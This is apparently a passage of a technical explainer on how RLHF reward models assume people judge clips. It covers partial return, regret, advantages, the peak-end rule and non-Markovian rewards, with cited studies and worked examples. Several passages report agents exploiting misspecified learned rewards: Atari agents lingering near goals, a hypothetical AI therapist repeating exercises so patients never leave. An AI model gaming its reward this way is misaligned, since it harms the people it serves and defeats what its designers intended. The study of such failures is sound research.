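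The program will still return the scores that minimise its loss. If her choices follow the logistic curve and the program is trained on unlimited comparisons of all 28 pairs of the eight possible clips, it will score a good step about 0.94 above an idle one, although the true difference is 5. If it is trained on only the three pairs in the last paragraph, equally often, the difference in scores shrinks to 0.41. She usually picks idle-idle-good over good-good-idle, even though it has fewer good steps. If this pair is added and comes up twice as often as each of the others, the program will score a good step 0.2 below an idle one.

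When the assumed model is wrong, the choice of pairs can affect what the program eventually learns as well as how fast it learns. The choice affects only the speed of learning if the model is correct and identifiable.

An agent that can freely choose each step will behave perfectly if the reward for a good step is 0.94 higher than for idling, or even 0.41 higher. If it is 0.2 lower, the agent will idle forever. The size of the difference matters when the agent faces a trade-off. If an engineer subtracts 1 from the reward of every good step to account for battery use, a good step is still worth taking if it is valued at its true 5, but not if it is valued at 0.94.

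### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a different mismatch, in which people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return. The regret model fitted people's choices better in the delivery game, so this mismatch may be common in practice.

The *optimal advantage* of an action is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The program will learn these advantages and treat them as rewards. On ordinary road in the delivery game, where every move has a true reward of −1, it would learn a score of 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away from it.

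If the program learns the advantages exactly, the mistake does no harm. The best available score in every state is 0, so the most an agent can collect from any state onward is also 0. It collects this total by always taking actions that score 0, which are the optimal actions under the true reward. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future total is 0 in every state.

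The mistake can even speed up training, because the best action already has the highest immediate score and the agent doesn't have to discover the distant consequences of its actions. In simulated grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantages than on the true rewards. An agent could also skip this training and simply take the action with the highest score.

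As under partial return, comparisons of equally long clips give the same results if a constant is added to every score. If that constant is 1.5 in the delivery game, a move towards the destination scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. A van that drives back and forth then gains 1 per round trip, so if the program treats the scores as rewards without discounting, the van will never arrive. If the program instead takes the highest-scoring move each time, the van will go straight to its destination.

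Knox and colleagues found that when advantages are treated as rewards, the agent's behaviour depends on the *loop* with the highest total reward, where a loop is a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state. If some loop has a positive total, the agent will keep going forever, and if every loop has a negative total, it will end the episode. Either behaviour can be right or wrong, depending on the task. In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, treating advantages as rewards changed the agent's performance in only 75, and in 73 of these the loop totals correctly predicted whether performance improved or worsened.

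Including clips with early endings made partial return work in the delivery game, but here it moved the best score in each state only part of the way to zero. Knox and colleagues think their analysis may explain why partial return works so well in practice despite describing people poorly. They still warn against relying on it, because the learned scores often make an agent seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason.

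### Fine-tuning language models

When raters compare two chatbot replies to the same text, each reply is a clip one step long. Training then improves each reply's score without considering the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and colleagues describe the chatbot Sparrow and early versions of ChatGPT this way. They call the zero discount factor an unexplained decision, since rewards in a task with many steps are normally added up over the whole task.

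They propose interpreting the scores as advantages instead. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but doesn't say which country she lives in, and raters prefer the reply that asks her. If the score is a reward, asking the question is valuable in itself, and a chatbot trained to maximise future reward might keep asking questions. If the score is an advantage, asking is the best reply at this point because it makes a better answer possible later. The chatbot should then choose the highest-scoring reply at every turn, whatever the discount factor. The training code stays the same, but developers no longer need to assume that the rest of the conversation doesn't matter.

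The interpretation would matter in practice if developers wanted to add up scores over a conversation. Comparing replies to the same text shows only how much better one is than another, so the program could raise the scores of all replies to a particular text by the same amount without changing its predictions. The conversation's total would include these arbitrary amounts. Knox and colleagues suggest using the regret model to learn a true reward function instead, but the known method for doing so has to update its approximation of the optimal advantage whenever the reward function changes, which is difficult for tasks as complex as conversation.

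### Mistaking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a mismatch that can be much more harmful than mistaking advantage for reward. In its introductory example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant might conclude that she prefers the taste of vegetables. If she actually chose them for her health, a healthier ice cream would serve her better.

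They describe an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and arrives at a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $M=100$, an agent that keeps moving earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Moving would then earn an average learned reward of about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone would earn 5. An agent that maximizes learned reward will therefore stay there, and its true reward will average −1 per step, the lowest possible.

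Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value can cause this. If the learned reward function mixes the true reward with any fixed share of the state value, the agent will stay on the stepping stone once the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit.

They also show how human comparisons can cause this confusion. Suppose people judge by the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of a clip's final state, and the program shows them pairs of single moves from the same state. The reward for the shared starting state cancels, so people's choices depend only on the values of the two states where the moves end. A program that assumes partial return and gives each state one score will learn these values as if they were rewards. In the example, the stepping stone is worth about 97 more than the common state and the goal about 99 more. Staying on the stepping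 stone therefore earns almost as much learned reward as being at the goal, and the agent can stay there indefinitely.

Treating advantages as rewards avoids this trap, because staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of about −2 and moving on has an advantage of 0. When used as rewards, advantages penalise an agent for failing to make progress, whereas state values reward it for being in a promising position.

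Whether the program learns values or advantages depends partly on the form of the reward function. When both clips start in the same state, subtracting that state's value from both doesn't change the comparison, so the same answers fit either one. A reward function that scores only states has to record the values of the states the moves lead to. One that scores actions in each state can record their advantages, though the answers still don't determine the general level of the scores in each state.

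Something similar happened to agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. As Marklund and colleagues recount, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function gave it credit for getting close to the key. In *Private Eye*, the agent paced under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

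Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. If the AI learned to value the short exercises for their own sake, it might repeat them forever, since a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward. The developers would presumably notice and fix this, but they might then have to fix the same problem with the next intermediate goal.

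The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. However, many real tasks have a goal that the agent can reach only rarely and a promising position where it can stay indefinitely.

### How errors in the model affect the reward

Most general results on wrong models of people concern *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program infers a reward function from a person's actions instead of their comparisons. The program usually assumes the Boltzmann model of noisily rational behaviour. These results don't apply directly to comparisons of clips, but they help show which errors are likely to be serious.

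Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a very wrong reward function. When actions vary continuously, one can invent, for any set of observed actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the person has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

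They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters of the reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the person's actual and assumed behaviour. Then, under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $c$ describes how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. If the divergence falls to a quarter, the limit on the squared error does too, so a more accurate model guarantees a smaller maximum error.

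The main condition is *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes even more rewarding. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails. They also assume that the data determine a unique reward function, but comparisons judged by partial return, for example, are often consistent with more than one.

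Hong and colleagues then had ten people play a lunar lander game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, and gradually moved their assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved. However, the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, which leaves much less room for error than a neural network reward function does.

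*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly which errors are harmless with unlimited data. If the program assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model, a wrong rationality parameter $\beta$ still leads to a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. The program will also find the optimal policies if people choose the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally, even if the model gets their error rates wrong. If the program assumes that people always act optimally, no error in that assumption is harmless.

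By analogy, a wrong choice rule should usually do less damage in RLHF than a wrong fitness decomposition. Someone whose errors follow Thurstone's curve instead of the logistic one still usually picks the clip that is better by her own standard. But the peak-end viewer usually picks idle-idle-good over good-good-idle, the opposite of what the sum predicts.

Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models can't guarantee the right optimal policies if the program has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the actions do. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the possible damage as a distance between two reward functions, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse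 and Abate describe as very large.

A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can matter a lot. Let $\Phi$ assign any number to each state. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't change how an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ ranks policies. But suppose $\Phi$ is 10,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, and the program assumes $\gamma=0.99$ when the correct value is 0.98. With the correct discount factor, the addition no longer cancels and leaves the equivalent of a bonus of $0.01\times 10{,}000=100$ every time the agent enters that state.

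This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that a wrong discount factor has a limited effect that grows only gradually with the error. The findings differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the possible rewards. If the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the program can't add 10,000 to the reward of an arbitrary state. Skalse and Abate consider all reward functions and ask what can be guaranteed in the worst case. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with tiny values can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

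Restricting the possible reward functions may therefore make learning safer, provided that the true one is still among them. The results also suggest that the regret model could be sensitive to errors in assumptions about how actions affect the world and how much people discount the future, since calculating regret requires both. Partial return uses neither when a program fits rewards to comparisons.

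### Biases that reveal more

A program that accounts for someone's bias can sometimes learn more from her than it could from a perfectly rational person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows this with simulated people. In one task, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way whether or not she cares strongly about speed, so her behaviour doesn't reveal how much she cares. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally.

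The program had to choose among four possible reward functions. It learned almost nothing from drivers who planned seven steps ahead. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, it gave the true reward function a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. In both cases, the program had correct information about how far ahead the drivers planned.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a bias based on duration neglect, in which a person plans for the single best moment instead of the total. At some strengths, this bias too made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour, if the program modelled it correctly. But when the program treated biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess before seeing their behaviour.

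In many cases the program needed only the type of bias, not its strength. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead and someone who discounts the future heavily are both short-sighted, and confusing the two still worked better than assuming noisy rationality. If the same is true of comparisons, a rough peak-end model could be useful even if nobody knows the exact weight of the ending. But Chan and colleagues simulated people choosing their own actions, not people judging clips, so their results don't show this.

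### The case for simple models

The best argument for simple models is that people have used them to train useful agents, from simulated robots that do backflips to widely used chatbots. An agent doesn't need an accurate reward function if an inaccurate one leads to the same actions. The sum of rewards is also much easier to fit than regret.

Collecting comparisons throughout training can correct some errors. If the program wrongly learns that idling is better than good steps, the agent will start to idle, and the viewer will see many clips with no good steps. She will prefer almost any clip that contains one, and her new answers will raise the score of good steps. This works only if some clips still show a good step. It is also less likely to correct an error that appears only over a long episode, such as staying at the top of a ladder, because in a short clip the agent may look close to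 its goal.

More data also helps when the assumed model is merely inefficient. In the delivery game, the difference between regret and partial return mattered most when there were few comparisons. But more data doesn't remove an error caused by the form of the model. However many times the peak-end viewer judges all 28 pairs, her answers lead to a difference of 0.94 between good and idle steps.

Another option is to rely less on comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward function written by an engineer and use comparisons only to correct it. Where the engineer's scores already agree with people's preferences, their method changes them as little as possible. Where they disagree, it mainly lowers the scores of steps in the rejected trajectory. When tested on tasks where the original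 reward function led to bad behaviour, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

The method still uses the sum. If our viewer prefers idle-idle-good to good-good-idle, the method will lower the engineer's score for good steps, as if the engineer had set it too high. The tests couldn't reveal this kind of mistake, because a program generated the preferences by applying the Bradley-Terry rule to the true totals.

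Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare whole trajectories instead of short segments to reduce the problems caused by wrong preference models. Viewers of complete episodes have nothing left to predict, and if the episodes also share a starting state and involve no chance, regret and partial return rank them the same way. But people are more likely to judge long episodes by a few memorable moments, so using longer clips probably makes the model less accurate about how people combine what they have seen.

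## Reward models that drop the plain sum

Several groups that doubt the sum have replaced it with other formulas. But a reward function that trains better agents isn't necessarily a better account of how people judge clips. A flexible network can fit labels more closely, or produce rewards that are easier for an agent to learn from, whether or not people judge clips the way its formula assumes.

### Learned weights

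Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the additive formula in two ways. They let the reward for a step depend on everything that happened earlier in the clip, and they multiplied each reward by a weight:

$$F(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on steps 1 to $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, so a fall at the end can change how much the first step counts. The choice rule is still the logistic curve.

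Both the rewards and the weights come from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. Its first layer reads the states and actions in order and produces a summary, at each step, of what has happened so far. A second layer turns each summary into a reward and two lists of numbers, a *query* $q_t$ and a *key* $k_t$. Comparing every query with every key gives the weights:

$$w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_{t'}}}$$

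The weights in a clip always add up to one, so this is an averaging model. That makes little difference here, because all the clips had 100 steps and the network could learn rewards 100 times larger.

Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, following written instructions. They compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset. For AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, the instructions were to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. An algorithm then used the learned rewards to train agents on recorded behaviour.

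For comparison, the researchers replaced their own labels with those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher sum of the task's built-in rewards, so the labels were exactly additive. The table shows average scores. For the maze and walking tasks, 100 is expert performance. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | Labels from | Built-in reward | Plain sum | Plain sum, rewards use history | Preference Transformer |
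|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| AntMaze | Program | 58.8 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 84.4 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | People | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Program | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer had the best average score on all three groups of tasks. But in AntMaze, it also scored nearly twice as high as the plain sum when the labels were additive. Additive labels weight every moment equally, so uneven weighting can't explain that improvement. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history helps the network produce rewards that guide the agent better.

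The hopping and walking tasks look more promising as evidence about people, because Preference Transformer beat the plain sum by 21 points with human labels and by almost nothing with the program's labels. However, most of the 21-point lead comes from one of the four datasets, where the plain sum averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 over eight runs. The methods scored about the same on the two walking datasets.

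The human labels often disagreed with the program's. In one pair, the program picked a robot that was closer to the goal but lying on its back. This shows that the built-in rewards left out something the labellers cared about. A plain sum of better step scores could have included it.

The learned weights may not show what people attend to. In two AntMaze clips that Kim and colleagues examined, the weights rose when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over, but very different weights can predict the same choices. Suppose a viewer judges clips by the peak-end rule, and the steps of clip B are worth 0, 0, 6 and 4 to her. The network could learn those four rewards with weights of 0, 0, ½ and ½, which gives the peak-end score of 5. It could also get 5 from equal weights of ¼ and rewards of 0, 0, 24 and −4, because a reward that depends on history can be lower when a step falls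 short of an earlier peak. No set of equally long clips would distinguish the first solution, which looks like the peak-end rule, from the second, which looks like a plain average.

The two solutions can lead to opposite behaviour because Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the comparisons. They train the agent on the rewards $\hat r_t$ alone. In the first solution, the unweighted rewards total 12 for clip A (3, 3, 3, 3) and 10 for clip B, so the agent prefers A. In the second, they total 12 for clip A (12, 0, 0, 0) and 20 for clip B, so the agent prefers B. Discarding the weights makes sense if they reflect a quirk of memory, but only if the network has learned that quirk in the weights and not in the rewards.

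The strongest argument for letting the reward depend on history comes from tasks where people clearly want something that a single step can't show. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach the one-legged Hopper to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward for this has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, and an agent trained with a reward computed from each step alone failed to learn the double backflip. This is evidence about what the viewers wanted, regardless of how they remember or weight the moments of a clip.

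The added flexibility requires a larger network. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) lists about 2.9 million parameters for Preference Transformer and 0.5 million for the alternative that uses history with a plain sum. Its own method doesn't train a separate reward network and was competitive on robotics tasks with methods that have two to ten times as many parameters.

### A reward model with a memory

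Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but give the person a changing *hidden state* $h$:

$$F(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

The function $\delta$ updates the hidden state $h$ after every step. Early and colleagues interpret $h$ in two ways. It could be a fact about the world that the viewer can see but the state description omits, such as whether the robot has picked up a key. It could also be in the viewer's mind, such as a mood caused by earlier events.

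To learn $R$ and $\delta$ together, they borrow from *multiple-instance learning*, a set of methods for data with labels on groups of items but not on the individual items. Here the group is a trajectory and the items are its steps. Their networks process the steps in order, updating a memory at each one, and training reduces the squared error between the predicted total and the trajectory's label. The label is a number, so someone would have to score whole trajectories, which Bewley and Lecue, writing in the same year, assumed observers can't do.

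The researchers tried three networks with a memory. The first predicted only the total reward, and they calculated each step's reward as the change in the predicted total when that step was added. These rewards were often poor, probably because nothing in training checked them. The second network predicted a reward at every step and added them up. The third also passed the latest step directly to the output, so the memory only had to store the past. This improved the results.

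A program produced all the labels for the five tasks, which were designed to depend on history. In four of them, an agent moves around a square and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but its state contains only its position. In one of these, the treasure gives no reward until the agent has visited another zone to get a key. In another, the treasure gives a reward of -1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. In the fifth task, a lunar lander had to land, wait 50 steps, then take off again and hover.

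An agent that sees only its position can't tell whether it has the key. Early and colleagues therefore train the agent on the network's rewards and add the network's memory to the agent's state. Their agents did as well as agents given the true hidden state and rewards, and sometimes better. This shows that the method can recover a dependence on history when there is one, but not that human judgements have such a dependence. The researchers also knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough.

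Kim and colleagues' alternative with history and a plain sum uses the third of these networks, so their experiments with human comparisons provide a partial test. The alternative did only slightly better than ordinary step rewards in AntMaze and worse on the robot arm. But the researchers didn't give the agents the network's memory. When they added the reward predicted for the previous step to the agent's inputs, Preference Transformer's AntMaze average fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect that the training algorithm's settings suited agents without a memory.

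### Regret without a reward function

The regret model is awkward to fit because the value of optimal play changes whenever the candidate reward function does. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by learning a policy directly from the comparisons.

They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. A number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy $\pi^*$ then chooses at random but favours better actions, and its probabilities are linked to the optimal advantage (the negative of regret) by

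$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives a score for a clip that contains neither rewards nor state values:

$$F(\sigma)=\sum_t \gamma^{t}\,\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Training adjusts the policy so that clips people chose score higher than clips they rejected, which makes the actions in the chosen clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. With $\alpha=1$, if only two actions are available and people prefer one of them 90% of the time, the policy will learn to take that action 90% of the time. This is ordinary supervised learning, so training needs neither a simulator nor a second stage of reinforcement learning. The method also removes the ambiguity about adding a constant to every score, since the action probabilities in each state must sum to one.

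Hejna and colleagues prove that their method finds a person's optimal policy if she follows this regret model, with logistic errors, and gives unlimited comparisons. On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images as input, the method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks.

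These results measure how well the robots performed. For evidence that people judge by regret, Hejna and colleagues rely on the delivery game of Knox and colleagues. The bonus for unpredictability also changes the model of the viewer without any psychological motivation. If ten actions are equally good in some state, the best policy takes each with probability 0.1, so each scores $\alpha\log 0.1$, or about $-2.3\alpha$. If only one action is acceptable, it scores close to zero. With $\alpha=0.1$ and no discounting, the model gives a 91% chance that a viewer will prefer ten steps of the only acceptable move to ten steps that each had nine equally good alternatives. It is hard to see why the viewer would prefer either, since both robots behaved faultlessly.

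Later work applies the regret approach to new settings. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) extends contrastive preference learning to policies that must also be safe. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret to fine-tune language models, on the grounds that people giving feedback look ahead and compare what happened with imagined alternatives. This is a plausible argument for using regret, but it doesn't measure how people judge.

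### Methods that start from the peak-end rule

*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the peak-end rule to reduce the work of people who label their own emotions. To label a video game session, a player normally watches a recording of all of it and reports how excited she felt throughout. PREFAB predicts where her excitement changed sharply, asks her to label only those stretches, and fills in the rest by interpolation.

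The prediction comes from a network that compares two moments of a session and estimates whether excitement was higher, lower or about the same in the second. Moon and colleagues trained it on data from more than 120 people who played nine games and recorded their excitement. To apply the peak-end rule to a continuous session, they treat each sharp change as the peak of a new event and the end of the previous one. In a study with 25 participants, PREFAB reduced mental and physical workload and increased people's confidence in their labels. The researchers detected no loss of quality.

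This shows that labelling selected moments can work, but it doesn't test the peak-end rule. The rule describes how people form one overall judgement, while PREFAB produces a moment-to-moment record of feelings. A few labels and a smooth line between them could reproduce that record well even if people judged the whole session by its average.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use data that come closer to judgements of a robot. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop it to change its path. Wang and Fitzgerald consider two hypotheses about how good the robot's behaviour seemed to these people in the moments before they stepped in. One is that it seemed to get steadily worse. The other, called *peak-and-drop* and inspired by the peak-end rule, is that it seemed to improve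 up to some point and then deteriorate.

Each hypothesis implies comparisons between neighbouring moments. Under steady decline, each moment is worse than the one before. Under peak-and-drop, moments get better until the peak and worse after it. Nobody recorded when the peak occurred, so the program has to estimate its timing together with the value of the robot's behaviour. Wang and Fitzgerald then tested whether the learned values could identify the person's goal and predict how soon a correction would come.

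Steady decline did better than peak-and-drop on both tests. In the runs used to choose between models, its error in identifying the goal was 0.16, against 0.24 for peak-and-drop, though the margins of error overlapped slightly. The difference was clearer for predictions of when people would step in, which were off by an average of 0.94 seconds for steady decline and 1.11 seconds for peak-and-drop.

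The result counts against this shape but not against the peak-end rule. Someone could see a robot's behaviour get steadily worse and still judge the episode afterwards by its best and last moments. The corrections also include only cases where the person eventually stepped in, which favours any model in which things get worse. Peak-and-drop also had an extra unknown to estimate, so it might have done worse partly because it was harder to fit.

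### Turning a peak-end score into step rewards

Suppose we knew that someone judges clips by the peak-end rule, and we wanted an agent to maximise the resulting score, leaving aside whether anyone should want this. The score applies to a whole trajectory, but we can still turn it into a reward for each step.

Let $x_t$ be the value of step $t$ to the viewer and $M_t$ the highest value so far. If the trajectory stopped at step $t$, its peak-end score would be

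$$G_t=\tfrac12\,(M_t+x_t),\qquad M_t=\max(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

Set $G_0=0$ and reward each step by the change in this score, $r_t=G_t-G_{t-1}$. As with the lunar lander's built-in reward, the intermediate scores cancel, which leaves $G_T$, the peak-end score of the complete trajectory. Here is the calculation for clip B:

| Step | Value $x_t$ | Highest so far $M_t$ | Score so far $G_t$ | Reward $r_t$ |
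|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The rewards add up to 5. The last step is worth 4 but has a negative reward because it replaces an ending worth 6. To calculate the reward, the program needs the highest value so far and the value of the previous step. If the state includes both, the reward depends only on the current state and action, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

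The cancellation is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, clip B's rewards add up to about 4.1. The program can correct for this by using $r_t=\gamma G_t-G_{t-1}$, whose discounted total is $\gamma^{T}G_T$. The agent then ranks episodes by their peak-end scores again, provided they all have the same length $T$.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. Let $f$ be any function of the step values, and let $h_t$ be a summary of the values before step $t$. If the program can calculate both the new summary and the change in $f$ from the previous summary and the latest value, then an agent that maximises the sum of these changes also maximises the expected value of $f$. This holds even when outcomes depend on chance.

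To be practical, the summary must stay small. One number is enough for the maximum or minimum. For the average, the program needs the total and the number of steps. A mixture of the average and the peak-end score, which seems closer to how people judge long episodes, needs four numbers: the total, the number of steps, the highest value and the last value. The median is harder, because almost any earlier value could still turn out to be the middle one. The complete list of past values always works as a summary, but it grows with every step.

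Nägele and colleagues use a small example to show why the agent itself needs the summary. The agent first receives a reward of 1 or −1 at random. It then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. Its score is the lower of the two rewards. The agent should choose the risky action after a first reward of 1 but the safe one after −1, because a second reward of 1 can't then raise the score. An agent that remembers the first reward can do this and averages −0.15, while an earlier method that ignored the first reward averaged −0.5.

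Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep the state as it is and change the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the value of what follows. They replace "plus" with other operations, such as taking the larger of the two. For more complicated formulas, the program keeps several statistics of the future rewards and combines them at the end. One could handle the peak-end score by keeping the highest reward and the last reward. Working backwards through clip B, these are 4 and 4 after one step, then 6 and 4 at every step after that, which again gives a score of 5.

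Leaving the state unchanged avoids some of the added complexity, but the agent can't adapt to the rewards it has already received. In the example from Nägele and colleagues, a policy that ignores the first reward averages at most −0.2, which it achieves by always taking the risk.

The same kind of summary works for another formula from psychology, prospect theory, which describes people as giving too much weight to unlikely outcomes and disliking losses more than they like equal gains. An agent that maximises a prospect-theory score may need to act differently when it is ahead than when it is behind. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the reward collected so far in the state, and proves that a policy with this extra number can produce the same distribution of states and reward totals as a policy that remembers the full history.

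Some histories are easier to summarise as events than as numbers. *LANTERN* (2026) describes the standard approach, which adds a *finite automaton* to the state. A finite automaton is a list of possible situations with rules for moving between them. A robot that should apologise only after bumping into someone needs just two. A bump moves it from "nothing to apologise for" to "owes an apology", and an apology moves it back. Apologising can then earn a reward when the robot owes an apology and a penalty when it does not.

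### What it costs

Every extra item in the state multiplies the number of situations an agent may have to learn about. If a task has 1,000 states and the program records the highest value so far on a ten-point scale, there are up to 10,000 combinations. Recording the previous value as well gives up to 100,000. A neural network can generalise between similar combinations, so it will probably need more experience, but not 100 times as much. Storing the whole history would require far more experience. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) avoids storing the whole history when it combines goals with different discount factors, by adding only one number to the state for each goal.

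The agent may also find it harder to learn which actions helped. When the score is a maximum, every step that doesn't set a new record earns zero reward. Nägele and colleagues found that learning started slowly in problems with many hundreds of steps, probably because the agent received no reward for almost the whole trajectory. They suggest starting with short trajectories and lengthening them during training.

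But agents can also learn better or faster from a score that isn't a sum. In a lunar lander task that required avoiding high speeds, Nägele and colleagues found that an agent penalised for its maximum speed reached a better compromise between speed and a good landing than one penalised for its squared speed at every step. In another task, agents that simplified diagrams of quantum programs reached top performance in about half as many training steps when they were rewarded for the best diagram found along the way instead of the sum of their improvements, which in this task equals the final diagram's improvement over the starting one. Agents rewarded for the best diagram could make a diagram temporarily worse without losing any reward.

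All of these conversions start with known step values and a known formula. RLHF has to learn the values from comparisons, and here the peak-end rule loses one of the sum's main advantages, that each comparison adjusts the score of every step. Suppose the program assumes the peak-end rule and gives clip B an 88% chance of beating clip A, but the viewer picks A. The peak-end rule lowers only the scores of B's third and fourth steps, each half as strongly as the sum would, whereas the sum would lower the score of every step in B. In a 200-step clip, the peak-end rule would adjust at most two steps. Early in training, the network may also misidentify the peak and adjust the wrong step's score.

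A smoother version of the maximum would spread the adjustments more widely. One candidate from Tang and colleagues' list of formulas is the logarithm of $e^{x_1}+\dots+e^{x_T}$. For clip B, it gives 88% of the adjustment to the step worth 6, 12% to the step worth 4, and almost nothing to the others. It also makes duration matter somewhat again, because repeating the same value $n$ times raises the result by $\log n$. A program could use such a formula to fit the step values and then train the agent on their plain sum, without enlarging the agent's state.

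## What a psychologically plausible fitness model would need

The rival models of how people judge a clip disagree about how much each step counts, and about how far the viewer looks beyond the clip's edges. Bewley and Lecue mention a hypothesis, from an earlier review by Knox and colleagues of how people teach agents, that an overall judgement mixes what the viewer has seen with what she expects to happen next. One formula can express such a mixture:

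$$F(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t\,r_t \;+\; b\,V(s_T)\;-\;k\,V(s_0)$$

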